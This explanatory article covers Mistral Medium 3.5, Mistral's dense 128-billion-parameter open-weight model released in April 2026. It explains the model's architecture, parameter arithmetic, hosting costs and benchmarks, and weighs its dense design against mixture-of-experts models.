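# Mistral Medium 3.5: its dense 128B design, open weights and four-GPU self-hosting

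## What Mistral released in April 2026

Mistral Medium 3.5 is a large language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 29 April 2026. It has 128 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a "dense" model, which means it uses all of its parameters to process every piece of text. It accepts text and images and produces text. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish them. Mistral said that users could run it themselves on "as few as four GPUs", the processors that do most AI computing.

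Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Paris-based Mistral in April 2023. Cybernews wrote in *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* that many observers regard it as Europe's strongest challenger to the American and Chinese AI companies. Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round.

Mistral AI announced the model in *Remote agents in Vibe. Powered by Mistral Medium 3.5*, which also introduced coding agents that run in Mistral's cloud and a new mode for long tasks in Le Chat, the company's chat assistant. (An agent is a program in which a model works through a task step by step, calling other software as it goes.) Medium 3.5 became the default model in Le Chat and in Vibe, Mistral's coding tool. It replaced Medium 3.1, a general chat model; Magistral, built for step-by-step reasoning; and Devstral 2, built for code. Users can choose with each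 request whether the model reasons at length first or replies at once.

Mistral reported that Medium 3.5 scored 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software that a model has to fix. That put the model ahead of Devstral 2 and of Qwen3.5 397B A17B, a Chinese model with three times as many parameters. On τ³-Telecom, which simulates customer service at a phone company, Mistral reported 91.4%.

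Hugging Face hosts the files and a model card, a page of specifications and instructions. The card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, lists eleven of the "dozens" of languages that the model supports, including English, French, Korean and Arabic. It also links to EAGLE, a small companion model that speeds up the large one. At first, an incorrect entry in the configuration for Transformers, a widely used software library, made the model perform worse on long inputs, and compressed copies that other people made from that configuration had the same fault. Mistral has corrected the entry, but anyone with an early compressed copy needs a new one.

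### The release date

Mistral has published three different dates for the model. Its documentation page, *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), and its developer *Changelog* both give 28 April. *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page on the whole Medium 3 family in the legal section of the company's website, gives the release date as 29 April. Later copies of the announcement are dated 22 May, and Mistral's news feed lists the same post at 15:01 GMT that day.

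Mistral launched Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026, though one documentation entry is dated the day before. A later copy of the announcement is dated 22 May, which could lead a reader to think that Mistral launched the model twice, or almost a month later than it did. The changelog lists no model release on 22 May, and the German technology site heise online had covered the launch by 30 April. Its article, *Mistral AI*, gives the same parameter count, number of GPUs and prices as the May copy.

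On 22 May, Mistral deprecated Medium 3, its model from the year before, meaning it told customers to stop building on it. It named Medium 3.5 as the replacement in *Mistral Medium 3* (Mistral AI, 2025), which may be why the announcement got a new date. The confusion over the date seems to have reached the press. When Mistral presented its next large model in October, Cybernews reported that the company had released no new model since May.

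### Parameters, tokens and memory

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The formula y = 2x + 1 has two such numbers, the 2 and the 1, while Medium 3.5 has 128 billion. Engineers call them parameters when counting them and weights when talking about the files that hold them, but the two words are mostly interchangeable. "Open weights" means that other people can download these numbers and run the model. The term doesn't imply access to the training data or training code, and the licence may still limit use.

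The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. The model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the whole calculation. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, counting the question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. Medium 3.5 has a context window of 256k, or 262,144 tokens (256 times 1,024), which is nearly 200,000 English words, or two long novels.

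A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once. It has its own fast memory, which must hold the model's weights for the model to run at a good speed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory.

The memory the weights need, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bytes each parameter takes, since a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

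| Number format | Bytes per parameter | Weights of a 128B model |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 256 GB |
| FP8 | 1 | 128 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 64 GB |

The files Mistral published contain numbers in both BF16 (16-bit) and FP8 (8-bit) formats. Converting numbers to fewer bits is called quantisation, and it usually reduces quality somewhat because it rounds each number more coarsely. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. Other developers soon uploaded dozens of quantised versions of Medium 3.5 to Hugging Face.

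GPU memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the model's weights. For every token of a conversation, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it will need again for each later token, and it stores them in this cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of people using the model at the same time, while the weights take up the same space regardless of the number of users. If a model stores a quarter of a megabyte per token, for example, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 2.5 GB, and twenty such conversations at once take 50 GB.

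### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Most large open models of 2026 are mixtures of experts (MoE) rather than dense models. Much of an MoE model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters, which must all be stored, therefore outnumber its active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token. In a dense model the two numbers are equal.

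Six weeks before Medium 3.5, Mistral released Small 4, which has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), the model has 119 billion parameters in total and 6 billion active ones, or 8 billion including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The two models are almost the same size on disk, at 119 GB for Small 4 and 128 GB for Medium 3.5 with one byte per parameter, but Medium 3.5 uses about twenty times as many parameters for each token.

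An MoE model can need more hardware than its small active parameter count suggests. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them must stay available. systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* notes that sparse activation reduces the arithmetic per token but does not reduce storage to the active count. The speedup is also smaller in practice than the ratio of total to active parameters suggests, because it depends on memory bandwidth, routing overhead and how many requests the machine handles at once.

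### Self-hosting and the API

One of the two ways to use a model like Medium 3.5 is through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get the answer back. Mistral charged for this only by usage, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer would cost 2.25 cents.

The other way is self-hosting, in which users run the downloaded weights on hardware they own or rent. No text has to go to Mistral, but the GPUs cost the same whether they are busy or idle, and somebody has to maintain them. Users who have the weights can also keep running them after Mistral stops offering the model. Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 on its platform on 31 October 2026 in favour of Mistral Large 4.

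Only open weights give outsiders this choice. Cybernews notes that many Chinese models have open weights, while the top American models tend to be available only through their developers' servers. Mistral kept the weights of Medium 3 and Medium 3.1 closed, so Medium 3.5 was the first model in the Medium 3 family that outsiders could download.

### Mistral's models from 2024 to 2026

Mistral made its name partly with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2023. It then built large dense models before returning to mixture of experts with Large 3, two years after Mixtral. In the table, B stands for billion.

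| Model | Release | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | Dense | 123B | 123B | Open |
| Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | MoE | 675B | 41B | Open |
| Devstral 2 | 9 December 2025 | Dense | 123B | 123B | Open |
| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | MoE | 119B | 6B | Open |
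| **Medium 3.5** | 29 April 2026 | Dense | 128B | 128B | Open |
| Large 4 | 6 October 2026 (preview) | MoE | 1,000B | 49B | Open since 29 October |

The figures for Large 3 come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and those for Large 4 come from its *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's technical documentation for the finished Large 4 gives slightly higher figures, about 1,050 billion total and 52 billion active parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*.

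The names don't reliably indicate how much computing each model does. Medium 3.5 uses about three times as many parameters per token as Large 3 and more than two and a half times as many as Large 4. However, Large 3 has about five times as many parameters to keep in memory as Medium 3.5, and Large 4 has about eight times as many. Medium 3.5 is close in size to Large 2 and Devstral 2, the two earlier dense models in the table.

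### Four open questions

Why did Mistral build a dense model when it had released a sparse one of nearly the same total size six weeks earlier and returned to the sparse design for Large 4?

It is unclear whether four GPUs are enough to host the model. The announcement does not specify which GPU, and the model card's sample commands for two common model-serving programs split the model across eight GPUs.

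Mistral calls the licence for Medium 3.5 a "Modified MIT License". The ordinary MIT licence lets anyone do almost anything with the material, but Mistral makes exceptions for companies with large revenue.

Press coverage linked Medium 3.5 to digital sovereignty, which means control over one's data and computing without dependence on a foreign company or jurisdiction. Heise online described it as a model for customers who put European data sovereignty, low API costs and self-hosting ahead of benchmark scores. The French press went further and presented it as a sovereign and private alternative to the American models.

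## How the dense model computes a token

Medium 3.5 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, revises that list in 88 successive layers, and converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. NVIDIA gives these dimensions in its documentation for NeMo AutoModel, a library for training models, and also lists 96 attention heads and 8 key-value heads.

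### From embedding to output

The model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and its embedding table holds a row of 12,288 numbers for each one. To process a token, the model first looks up that token's row.

The list of numbers then goes through 88 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block computes a correction and adds it to the list. The last layer therefore outputs the original list plus 176 corrections. The model rescales each block's input to a standard size, which keeps it from growing too large from layer to layer.

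Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The block multiplies the current token's list of numbers by three matrices (grids of weights) to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token so far by multiplying the current token's query and that token's key position by position and adding up the products. It converts the scores into fractions that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. A fourth matrix turns this average into the block's correction. In "Marie closed the window because she was cold", a high score for "Marie" at the token "she" brings in information about who "she" is.

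Each layer of Medium 3.5 has 96 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own query of 128 numbers (96 × 128 = 12,288), so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

Some models reduce computation by limiting most layers to the most recent tokens. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices in which three of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens. Medium 3.5 appears to have no such limit. SGLang, a program for serving models, lists Medium 3.5's attention as plain, and Devstral 2, the coding model that Medium 3.5 replaced, has the limit switched off in its configuration.

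The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Medium 3.5 uses a common variant called SwiGLU, for which Mistral's paper on its small dense models, *Ministral 3* (2026), gives the formula:

W₂(SiLU(W₁x) * W₃x)

Here x is the token's list of 12,288 numbers. The matrices W₁ and W₃ each expand it to 28,672 numbers. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The model then multiplies the two long lists entry by entry, so each number in the first scales the matching number in the second. W₂ shrinks the product back to 12,288 numbers.

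After layer 88, an output matrix gives each of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Grouped-query attention

The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. In ordinary multi-head attention, each query head has its own key head and value head, while in multi-query attention all the query heads share a single pair. *GQA* (2023), a paper from Google Research, introduced grouped-query attention as a compromise, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head.

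Medium 3.5 divides its query heads into eight groups of 12. For each token, it stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer. Ordinary attention would store 12,288 of each, so Medium 3.5's KV cache is one-twelfth the size. The smaller key and value matrices also reduce the parameter count by about 24 billion across the 88 layers.

### Stretching the context to 256k tokens

Comparing queries with keys doesn't account for word order unless something marks each token's position. Medium 3.5 uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which treat the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the difference between the query's and key's angles, and therefore on the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens and slow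 pairs help distinguish tokens that are far apart.

A model with rotary positions does badly on texts longer than those in its training, because the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023, *YaRN*). YaRN slows these pairs down so that their angles stay within the trained range even on a long text. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged, since slowing them would blur the difference between adjacent tokens. The model still needs some further training, but Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN took a tenth of the tokens that earlier methods needed.

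The *mistralai/Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* guide for vLLM, another serving program, gives a stretching factor of 64 over a base of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 262,144. Devstral 2's configuration has the same two numbers and also the cut-offs that determine how much each pair slows down. Pairs that complete more than four turns within 4,096 tokens keep their speed, pairs that complete less than one turn slow down 64-fold, and the few in between slow down by an intermediate amount. This leaves a little over a third of the pairs unchanged and slows about half by the full factor.

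The configuration error that hurt performance on long inputs at launch was in these settings. According to Hugging Face's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4*, the page for a 4-bit copy of the model, a YaRN multiplier was set to 1 instead of 0. The weights were fine, so Mistral could fix the model by changing one number in a text file.

### The vision encoder

A separate network handles images. It cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and processes them in its own 48 layers. Under SGLang's settings, each two-by-two block of squares is then merged into one. The largest image the model accepts, 1,540 by 1,540 pixels, has 110 × 110 squares, which become 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions after merging. A small network called the projector converts each position into a list of 12,288 numbers, and the text layers treat these lists much as they treat tokens. A full-size image therefore takes up a little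 over 1% of the context window.

Mistral trained this encoder from scratch for Medium 3.5 to handle images of different sizes and shapes. It has about 2.5 billion parameters, while the Ministral 3 models use a 410-million-parameter encoder that Mistral copied from an older model.

### Counting to 128 billion

These dimensions are enough to calculate the parameter count, because a matrix that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers has m × n weights. NVIDIA's page omits the feed-forward width of 28,672. That number and the vocabulary size come from a file on Hugging Face that appears to be a copy of Devstral 2's configuration.

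| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and attention output matrices | 2 × 12,288 × 12,288 | 302 million |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 12,288 × 1,024 | 25 million |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 12,288 × 28,672 | 1,057 million |
| One layer | Sum of the above | 1,384 million |
| All layers | 88 × 1,384 million | 121.8 billion |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 2 × 131,072 × 12,288 | 3.2 billion |
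| Vision encoder | From its file size | 2.5 billion |
| Projector | From its file size | 0.2 billion |
| **Total** | | **127.7 billion** |

The total rounds to Mistral's 128 billion. Medium 3.5's own file sizes also support the borrowed width. In the 4-bit copy on Hugging Face, the 88 layers take up 63.81 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The format uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which averages 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 121.8 billion weights take up the same 63.81 GiB. The same page lists the uncompressed layers at 200 GiB, but that must be a mistake, since 121.8 billion two-byte numbers take up 227 GiB.

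Almost three-quarters of the model's parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. Attention has 29 billion and the feed-forward blocks have 93 billion.

### The same text backbone as Devstral 2

NVIDIA describes Medium 3.5 as built on "the same text backbone" as Devstral 2. The sentence also lists the layers and heads, so "backbone" refers at least to the network's architecture. It could also mean that Mistral trained Devstral 2's weights further, which would have been much cheaper than training from scratch.

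Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, also has the same hidden size, feed-forward width, number of layers and both head counts, judging by the Hugging Face configuration of *magnum-v2-123b*, a model that outside developers made from it. A shared shape doesn't prove shared weights, because a company can train a new network in an old shape to take advantage of software already tuned for it.

There is some circumstantial evidence that Mistral reused weights for Medium 3.5. Mistral AI said that it trained both Large 3 and Large 4 "from scratch", but Medium 3.5's model card makes that claim only for the vision encoder. Mistral has also reused weights before. It made the largest Ministral 3 model by cutting the less important weights out of Mistral Small 3.1 and training what remained, then cut that model down to make the next one. *Ministral 3* describes the full procedure.

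The weights of both Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 are public, so anyone could test whether the models are related by comparing their matrices. If one model descends from the other, or both come from the same parent, their matrices should still resemble each other closely. Matrices from independent training runs would not, even if the networks had the same shape.

### What a mixture-of-experts layer does instead

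An MoE model keeps the attention blocks and replaces most or all of the large feed-forward blocks with many small ones, called experts. In Small 4, the router picks four of each layer's 128 experts for each token. One additional expert, the shared expert, runs for every token, according to vLLM's guide *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*.

*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router usually chooses experts. The router is a small matrix of weights. Multiplying the token's list of numbers by this matrix gives one score per expert, so 128 scores in Small 4. The layer keeps the four highest scores and converts them into proportions that sum to 1, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It runs only the four experts with those scores and adds up their outputs in these proportions, along with the output of the shared expert.

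For every token, the router in each MoE layer chooses one of about 10.7 million possible sets of four experts. The router and experts train together, and they develop a division of labour that improves the model's predictions, without anyone assigning an expert a subject such as law or French.

Small 4 runs 4 of its 128 experts, or 3%, for a given token, but uses about 5% of its parameters. The difference comes from the parts that every token goes through, mainly attention and the shared expert.

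### Operations per token

Each weight in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per token is about twice the number of active parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, applies this rule to both dense and MoE models. The memory column assumes one byte per parameter.

| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory for weights |
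|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | 128B | 256 billion | 128 GB |
| Large 2, Devstral 2 | 123B | 246 billion | 123 GB |
| Large 4 | 49B | 98 billion | 1,000 GB |
| Large 3 | 41B | 82 billion | 675 GB |
| Small 4 | 6B | 12 billion | 119 GB |

Small 4 needs less arithmetic and less memory than Medium 3.5, so the reason to choose Medium 3.5 has to be the quality of its answers.

The figures are approximate. A text token doesn't use the vision encoder, and looking up a row in the embedding table takes no multiplication, so Medium 3.5 needs about 247 billion operations per text token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* attributes only 39 billion of the 41 billion active parameters to the language model, so Large 3 needs about 78 billion. Small 4's figure would be 16 billion if it included the embedding and output layers.

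Long contexts add more arithmetic because the model compares each new token's query with every earlier key. By Erdil's formula, Medium 3.5 does about 4.3 million extra operations for each token already in the context. With 10,000 tokens of context, that adds 43 billion operations, which is modest next to the 256 billion for the weights. The extra work equals the work for the weights at about 59,000 tokens and exceeds a trillion operations with a full context window.

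### Serving many users at once

A GPU has to read each weight from memory before calculating with it, and the reading often takes longer than the calculation. Servers therefore process requests in batches, reading each weight once and applying it to one token from each of, say, 32 conversations. In a dense model, this batch needs 32 times the arithmetic of a single conversation but no more weight reads.

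An MoE model benefits less from this, because the 32 tokens choose different experts and the server has to read every expert that at least one of them needs. In Small 4, a given expert has a 31 in 32 chance of being left out by any one token. If the tokens choose independently and all experts are equally popular, the average number of experts the server reads in each layer for a batch of B tokens is:

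128 × (1 − (31/32)^B)

The next table applies this to Small 4. The second column leaves out the shared expert, and the last two leave out the embedding and output layers. Mistral's figures imply that roughly 115 billion of the model's parameters are in the 128 experts per layer and about 2 billion are in the parts that every token uses.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read per layer | Parameters read, Small 4 | Parameters read, Medium 3.5 |
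|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6B | 122B |
| 8 | 29 | 28B | 122B |
| 32 | 82 | 76B | 122B |
| 128 | 126 | 115B | 122B |

For a single user, Small 4 reads a twentieth as much weight data as Medium 3.5. With 32 users it reads more than half as much, and with 128 the two read nearly the same amount. Its advantage in arithmetic doesn't shrink as users are added, because each token still goes through only four experts and the shared one.

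Vankov and colleagues checked the formula against DeepSeek-R1, which uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, the same proportion as Small 4. The formula predicts that a batch of 8 tokens would use about 57 different experts and a batch of 32 about 163, and their measurements came close to both. But expert choices aren't quite independent in real text, and consecutive tokens from one request often shared two to three times as many experts as unrelated tokens did.

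The extra reading takes time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) argues that for moderate batches, an MoE layer's running time depends mainly on how many different experts the server has to fetch. Experiments in *BASE* (2026) support this. On three model designs, the time per step rose almost linearly as the limit on experts went from 4 to 32.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, has a similar effect to adding users. With eight users and three drafted tokens each, the large model processes 32 tokens per step, so Small 4 would read up to 82 experts per layer instead of 29. Medium 3.5 reads the same weights either way. Long prompts also use many experts, even with one user, because the model processes many of the prompt's tokens together.

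Engineers can recover part of the saving by routing the tokens in a batch towards the same experts. Vankov and colleagues' method adds up the router's scores over the batch, picks a limited set of experts and lets each token choose only from that set. It cut the number of experts used by up to 30% and raised output speed by up to 13%, while accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

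## Why Mistral built it dense, and whether that paid off

Mistral AI described Medium 3.5 as dense in both its announcement and its model card but didn't explain the choice in either, even though the design takes about twenty times as much arithmetic per token as Small 4's. The model card just lists "Dense 128B parameters" among the architectural choices. In the announcement, Mistral came closest to giving a reason when it promised strong performance "at a size" that four GPUs can hold, but that size depends on the number of parameters, and an MoE model can have the same number.

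Journalists and Nvidia have offered their own reasons for the dense design. Another possible reason is that Mistral already had a dense model of this shape.

### Reasons from outside Mistral

The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* describes the dense design as "a conservative call". It says dense models are expensive to run but simpler to operate, more dependable in production, and easier to ship as one product for chat, reasoning, code and agents.

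A dense model is simpler to run because it has no router to monitor and no experts to spread across GPUs, so there is no risk of overloading the GPUs that hold the most used experts. The Decoder offers no evidence on dependability, though, and the point about a single product is weak because Mistral had already merged its specialised models into a sparse one, Small 4. According to InformatiqueNews (2026), Small 4 combined Magistral, Devstral and the image model Pixtral in one set of weights and let users set its reasoning effort for each request.

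InformatiqueNews, a French trade publication, thinks a dense model is more predictable on long agentic jobs. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a dense model reads the same weights at every step, so an operator can forecast its time per step more easily than an MoE model's. Medium 3.5 also reads a lot per step, slightly more than Small 4 does even with every expert in use.

NVIDIA says Medium 3.5 needs less memory than MoE models of similar ability, so it fits on fewer GPUs, but its dense design gives up the speed of sparse activation. According to NVIDIA, this helps anyone who wants to serve the model or fine-tune it (train it further on new data) on a single node, which is one server, typically with eight GPUs. But NVIDIA validated its own fine-tuning recipe on eight nodes with 64 H100s in total, so the recipe doesn't show that fine-tuning works on one. Hugging Face's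 page for the model listed 13 fine-tuned versions, so some people did fine-tune it, though not necessarily on a single node.

The most likely explanation may be that Mistral extended an existing dense model. It had apparently been running networks of this shape since Large 2, 21 months earlier. Medium 3.5 had to replace Devstral 2 in the coding tool, and extending the old model would have been the quickest way to do that, though neither the announcement nor the model card confirms that Mistral did so.

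### Sparse models fit on four GPUs too

Medium 3.5's dense design isn't why it can run on four GPUs, though the press often mentioned the two together. Any set of GPUs that can hold its weights can also hold those of the sparse Small 4, which take up 9 GB less at one byte per parameter.

Mistral's larger sparse models also show that a GPU count means little without the type of GPU and the number format. Mistral released a 4-bit version of the 675-billion-parameter Large 3 that runs on a single server with eight A100s or H100s. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a quantised version of Large 4, which is far bigger than Medium 3.5, runs on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 GPUs.

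A narrower version of NVIDIA's argument still holds. If an MoE model needs more total parameters than a dense one to give equally good answers, the dense model offers more quality per gigabyte, so a buyer short of memory should prefer it. This can be tested by comparing Medium 3.5 with other models of about the same size.

### The argument on Hacker News

Programmers made the fullest case against the design in a Hacker News thread on launch day. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes there as antirez, said he was a fan of Mistral but could not understand the decision. He argued that Mistral, which had started the trend for open MoE models with Mixtral, was now training big dense models that suited neither local nor hosted use.

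For local use, Sanfilippo's alternative was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese MoE model that he had compressed to an 86 GB file, only somewhat larger than a 4-bit copy of Medium 3.5. He reported that it worked well as a coding agent on a Mac, at a speed no dense model of 120 billion parameters could reach. Another commenter, zozbot234, objected that models compressed to 2 bits often degrade badly in agentic work. Sanfilippo answered that he had reduced only the experts that the router chooses from, which make up most of the file, to about 2 bits. He had kept the routing, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through at 8 bits. A dense model is harder to compress this way because every token uses all of it. Sanfilippo relied on his own experience with the model and gave no benchmark scores.

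He argued that, for hosted use, Medium 3.5 was far behind the best models and not cheap to serve. The arithmetic supports his point about cost, since Small 4 needs less computation per token however many users share the server.

Few companies seem to have wanted to host Medium 3.5. *Comparación de modelos de IA medianos con pesos abiertos (40B-150B)*, a listing from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of language models, shows Mistral as the model's only provider, while 22 companies offer OpenAI's sparse gpt-oss-120b. The dense design may not be the reason, because Mistral is also the only listed provider of Small 4, which is sparse and has a permissive licence.

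Other commenters compared Medium 3.5 with a much smaller dense model, Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba had released a week earlier. One, YetAnotherNick, pointed out that the two had similar scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Codersera, citing Alibaba's model card, gives 77.2% for the Qwen model, and Mistral reported 77.6% for Medium 3.5. The gap is two of the benchmark's 500 problems. Both companies tested their own models, and small differences in set-up can easily change a score by more than that.

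The Qwen result was also a problem for MoE models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, relays Alibaba's claim that the new model beat the company's Qwen3.5 397B on all the major coding benchmarks, although its files take up 55.6 GB instead of 807 GB. In another copy of the thread, the user lostmsu noted that Alibaba's 122-billion-parameter MoE model had likewise been no better than its 27-billion-parameter dense one. lostmsu first offered this in Mistral's defence, but withdrew it after realising that Medium 3.5 was dense. An MoE model that only equals a smaller dense one still has the advantage of speed, which Medium 3.5 lacks because it is dense.

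A user called reissbaker, who wanted Mistral to succeed, called the release "kind of a flop" and suggested that a company able to train it could have trained an MoE model with 3 to 4 trillion parameters, 128 billion of them active. As far as arithmetic goes, this is right. A common estimate for the operations needed in training is

6 × active parameters × training tokens

so the two models would take about the same amount of computation for the same text. But 3 trillion parameters take up 1,500 GB even at 4 bits each. The suggestion would have given Mistral a stronger model to sell through its API, and nothing for a customer with a single server.

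The best defence in the thread came from simjnd, who estimated that at 4 bits per weight Medium 3.5 needs 70 GB, while the large Chinese MoE models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 need about 400 GB and almost 600 GB respectively. simjnd thought Mistral could do well with models that offer 80% of the best performance at 20% of the size.

Scores from that spring fit this surprisingly well. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GLM-5.1 a 51 and Kimi K2.5 a 47 on its Intelligence Index in April, and Design for Online's *Mistral* (2026) quotes an Artificial Analysis score of 39.2 for Medium 3.5 in early May. If both sources used the same version of the index, Medium 3.5 had 77% of GLM-5.1's score and 83% of Kimi K2.5's, with less than a fifth of the memory. These percentages don't measure relative usefulness, because some hard tasks need the capability that Medium 3.5 lacks.

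The defence holds when Medium 3.5 is compared with the giant MoE models, but not when it is compared with Qwen3.6-27B, which needs less than a quarter of the memory at the same precision. It also doesn't cover MoE models of Medium 3.5's size.

### Quality at a fixed size

If a dense model and a sparse model have the same total number of parameters and train on the same text, the dense one should give better answers because it does far more computation on each token. A buyer of a dense model would be paying for that higher quality per gigabyte.

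The two models need not train on the same amount of text, however. By the formula above, the computation that trains a dense 128-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens would train a model with 6 billion active parameters on about 21 trillion. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski et al., 2025) concluded that an MoE model can outperform a dense one even with the same memory and training compute. The paper's models had at most about 5 billion parameters, so the result is only suggestive for models 25 times that size.

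Artificial Analysis' scores allow a rough test on real products. Version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, including agentic office work, coding in a terminal, scientific reasoning and factual knowledge. The scores for the smaller models come from its *Comparación de modelos de IA pequeños con pesos abiertos (4B-40B)*. The table uses a model's reasoning mode where the company lists one separately.

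| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index v4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Dense | 28B | 28B | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | MoE | 125B | 10B | 32 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | MoE | 36B | 3B | 32 |
| **Medium 3.5** | Dense | 128B | 128B | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 31B | 31B | 29 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | MoE | 121B | 13B | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 117B | 5B | 24 |
| Small 4 | MoE | 119B | 6B | 20 |
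| Devstral 2 | Dense | 123B | 123B | 19 |

Medium 3.5 scored ten points higher than Small 4 in almost the same memory, so the dense design looks like a success if those are the only two models compared. A customer choosing between them for a fixed set of GPUs would have picked Medium 3.5 if quality mattered more than speed. Medium 3.5 also beat the MoE models of similar size from OpenAI and Nvidia.

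No one outside Mistral can tell how much of Medium 3.5's ten-point lead over Small 4 came from density. Devstral 2 has the same text network as Medium 3.5 and is just as dense, yet it scored 11 points lower, and a point below Small 4. The comparison is a little unfair to Devstral 2, because Mistral built it for code and not for the long reasoning that the index rewards. Still, it shows that a change of training can move the score by as much as that whole lead.

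The comparison with Qwen3.5 122B A10B is less favorable to Mistral. Alibaba released this MoE model earlier, and it is about the same size as Medium 3.5 but uses about a thirteenth as many parameters per token. It scored 32, two points higher than Medium 3.5, which is too small a lead to call it clearly better. But if density gave a large advantage per gigabyte, a dense model from a capable company should have been well ahead. NVIDIA's statement that comparable MoE models need more GPUs is therefore true of GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 but false of Qwen3.5 122B A10B.

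Qwen3.6 27B, which is also dense, scored seven points more than Medium 3.5, and it still scored 30 with its reasoning switched off. The table therefore supports Sanfilippo's specific view rather than a case against dense models in general. He thinks dense models have a place at a few tens of billions of parameters, where they are small enough to run at a reasonable speed, but that at 128 billion they have to be much better than their rivals to justify the extra computation.

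### Other independent results

Vals AI, another testing company, published its results two days after the launch. Medium 3.5 ranked 32nd of 46 models on the company's main index and 10th of the 18 with open weights. It solved 64.7% of the SWE-Bench Verified problems it was given, 13 points below Mistral's figure, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Vals AI used only its own selection of the benchmark's problems.

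Vals AI also compared the model with Large 3, Mistral's MoE model from five months earlier, which needs five times the memory.

| Test | Medium 3.5 | Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (subset) | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| Finance Agent | 46.1% | 18.1% |
| SAGE | 37.6% | 24.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.3% | 9.0% |
| Case Law v2 | 44.2% | 61.4% |

For anyone already running Large 3, Medium 3.5 was much better at everything except case law, and it freed most of their memory. But Vals AI ran Medium 3.5 at its high reasoning setting, and long reasoning helps a great deal on agentic tasks like these. The table therefore shows how much Mistral's models improved in five months, but it is weak evidence about dense models in general.

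A large model might still have an advantage in factual knowledge. In April, Artificial Analysis noted that models with about 30 billion parameters did badly on AA-Omniscience, a test of facts on which wrong answers lose points. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while Qwen3.5 397B scored −30. Artificial Analysis concluded that more parameters help with recall and that longer reasoning can't make up for having fewer. Users who need a model to answer factual questions without looking anything up may therefore have had a reason to prefer 128 billion parameters to 27 billion. But Qwen3.5 397B is an MoE model with only 17 billion active parameters, so its lead over Qwen3.5 27B can't come from doing more computation per token. Factual recall seems to depend on how many parameters a model stores, and a model doesn't have to be dense to store many.

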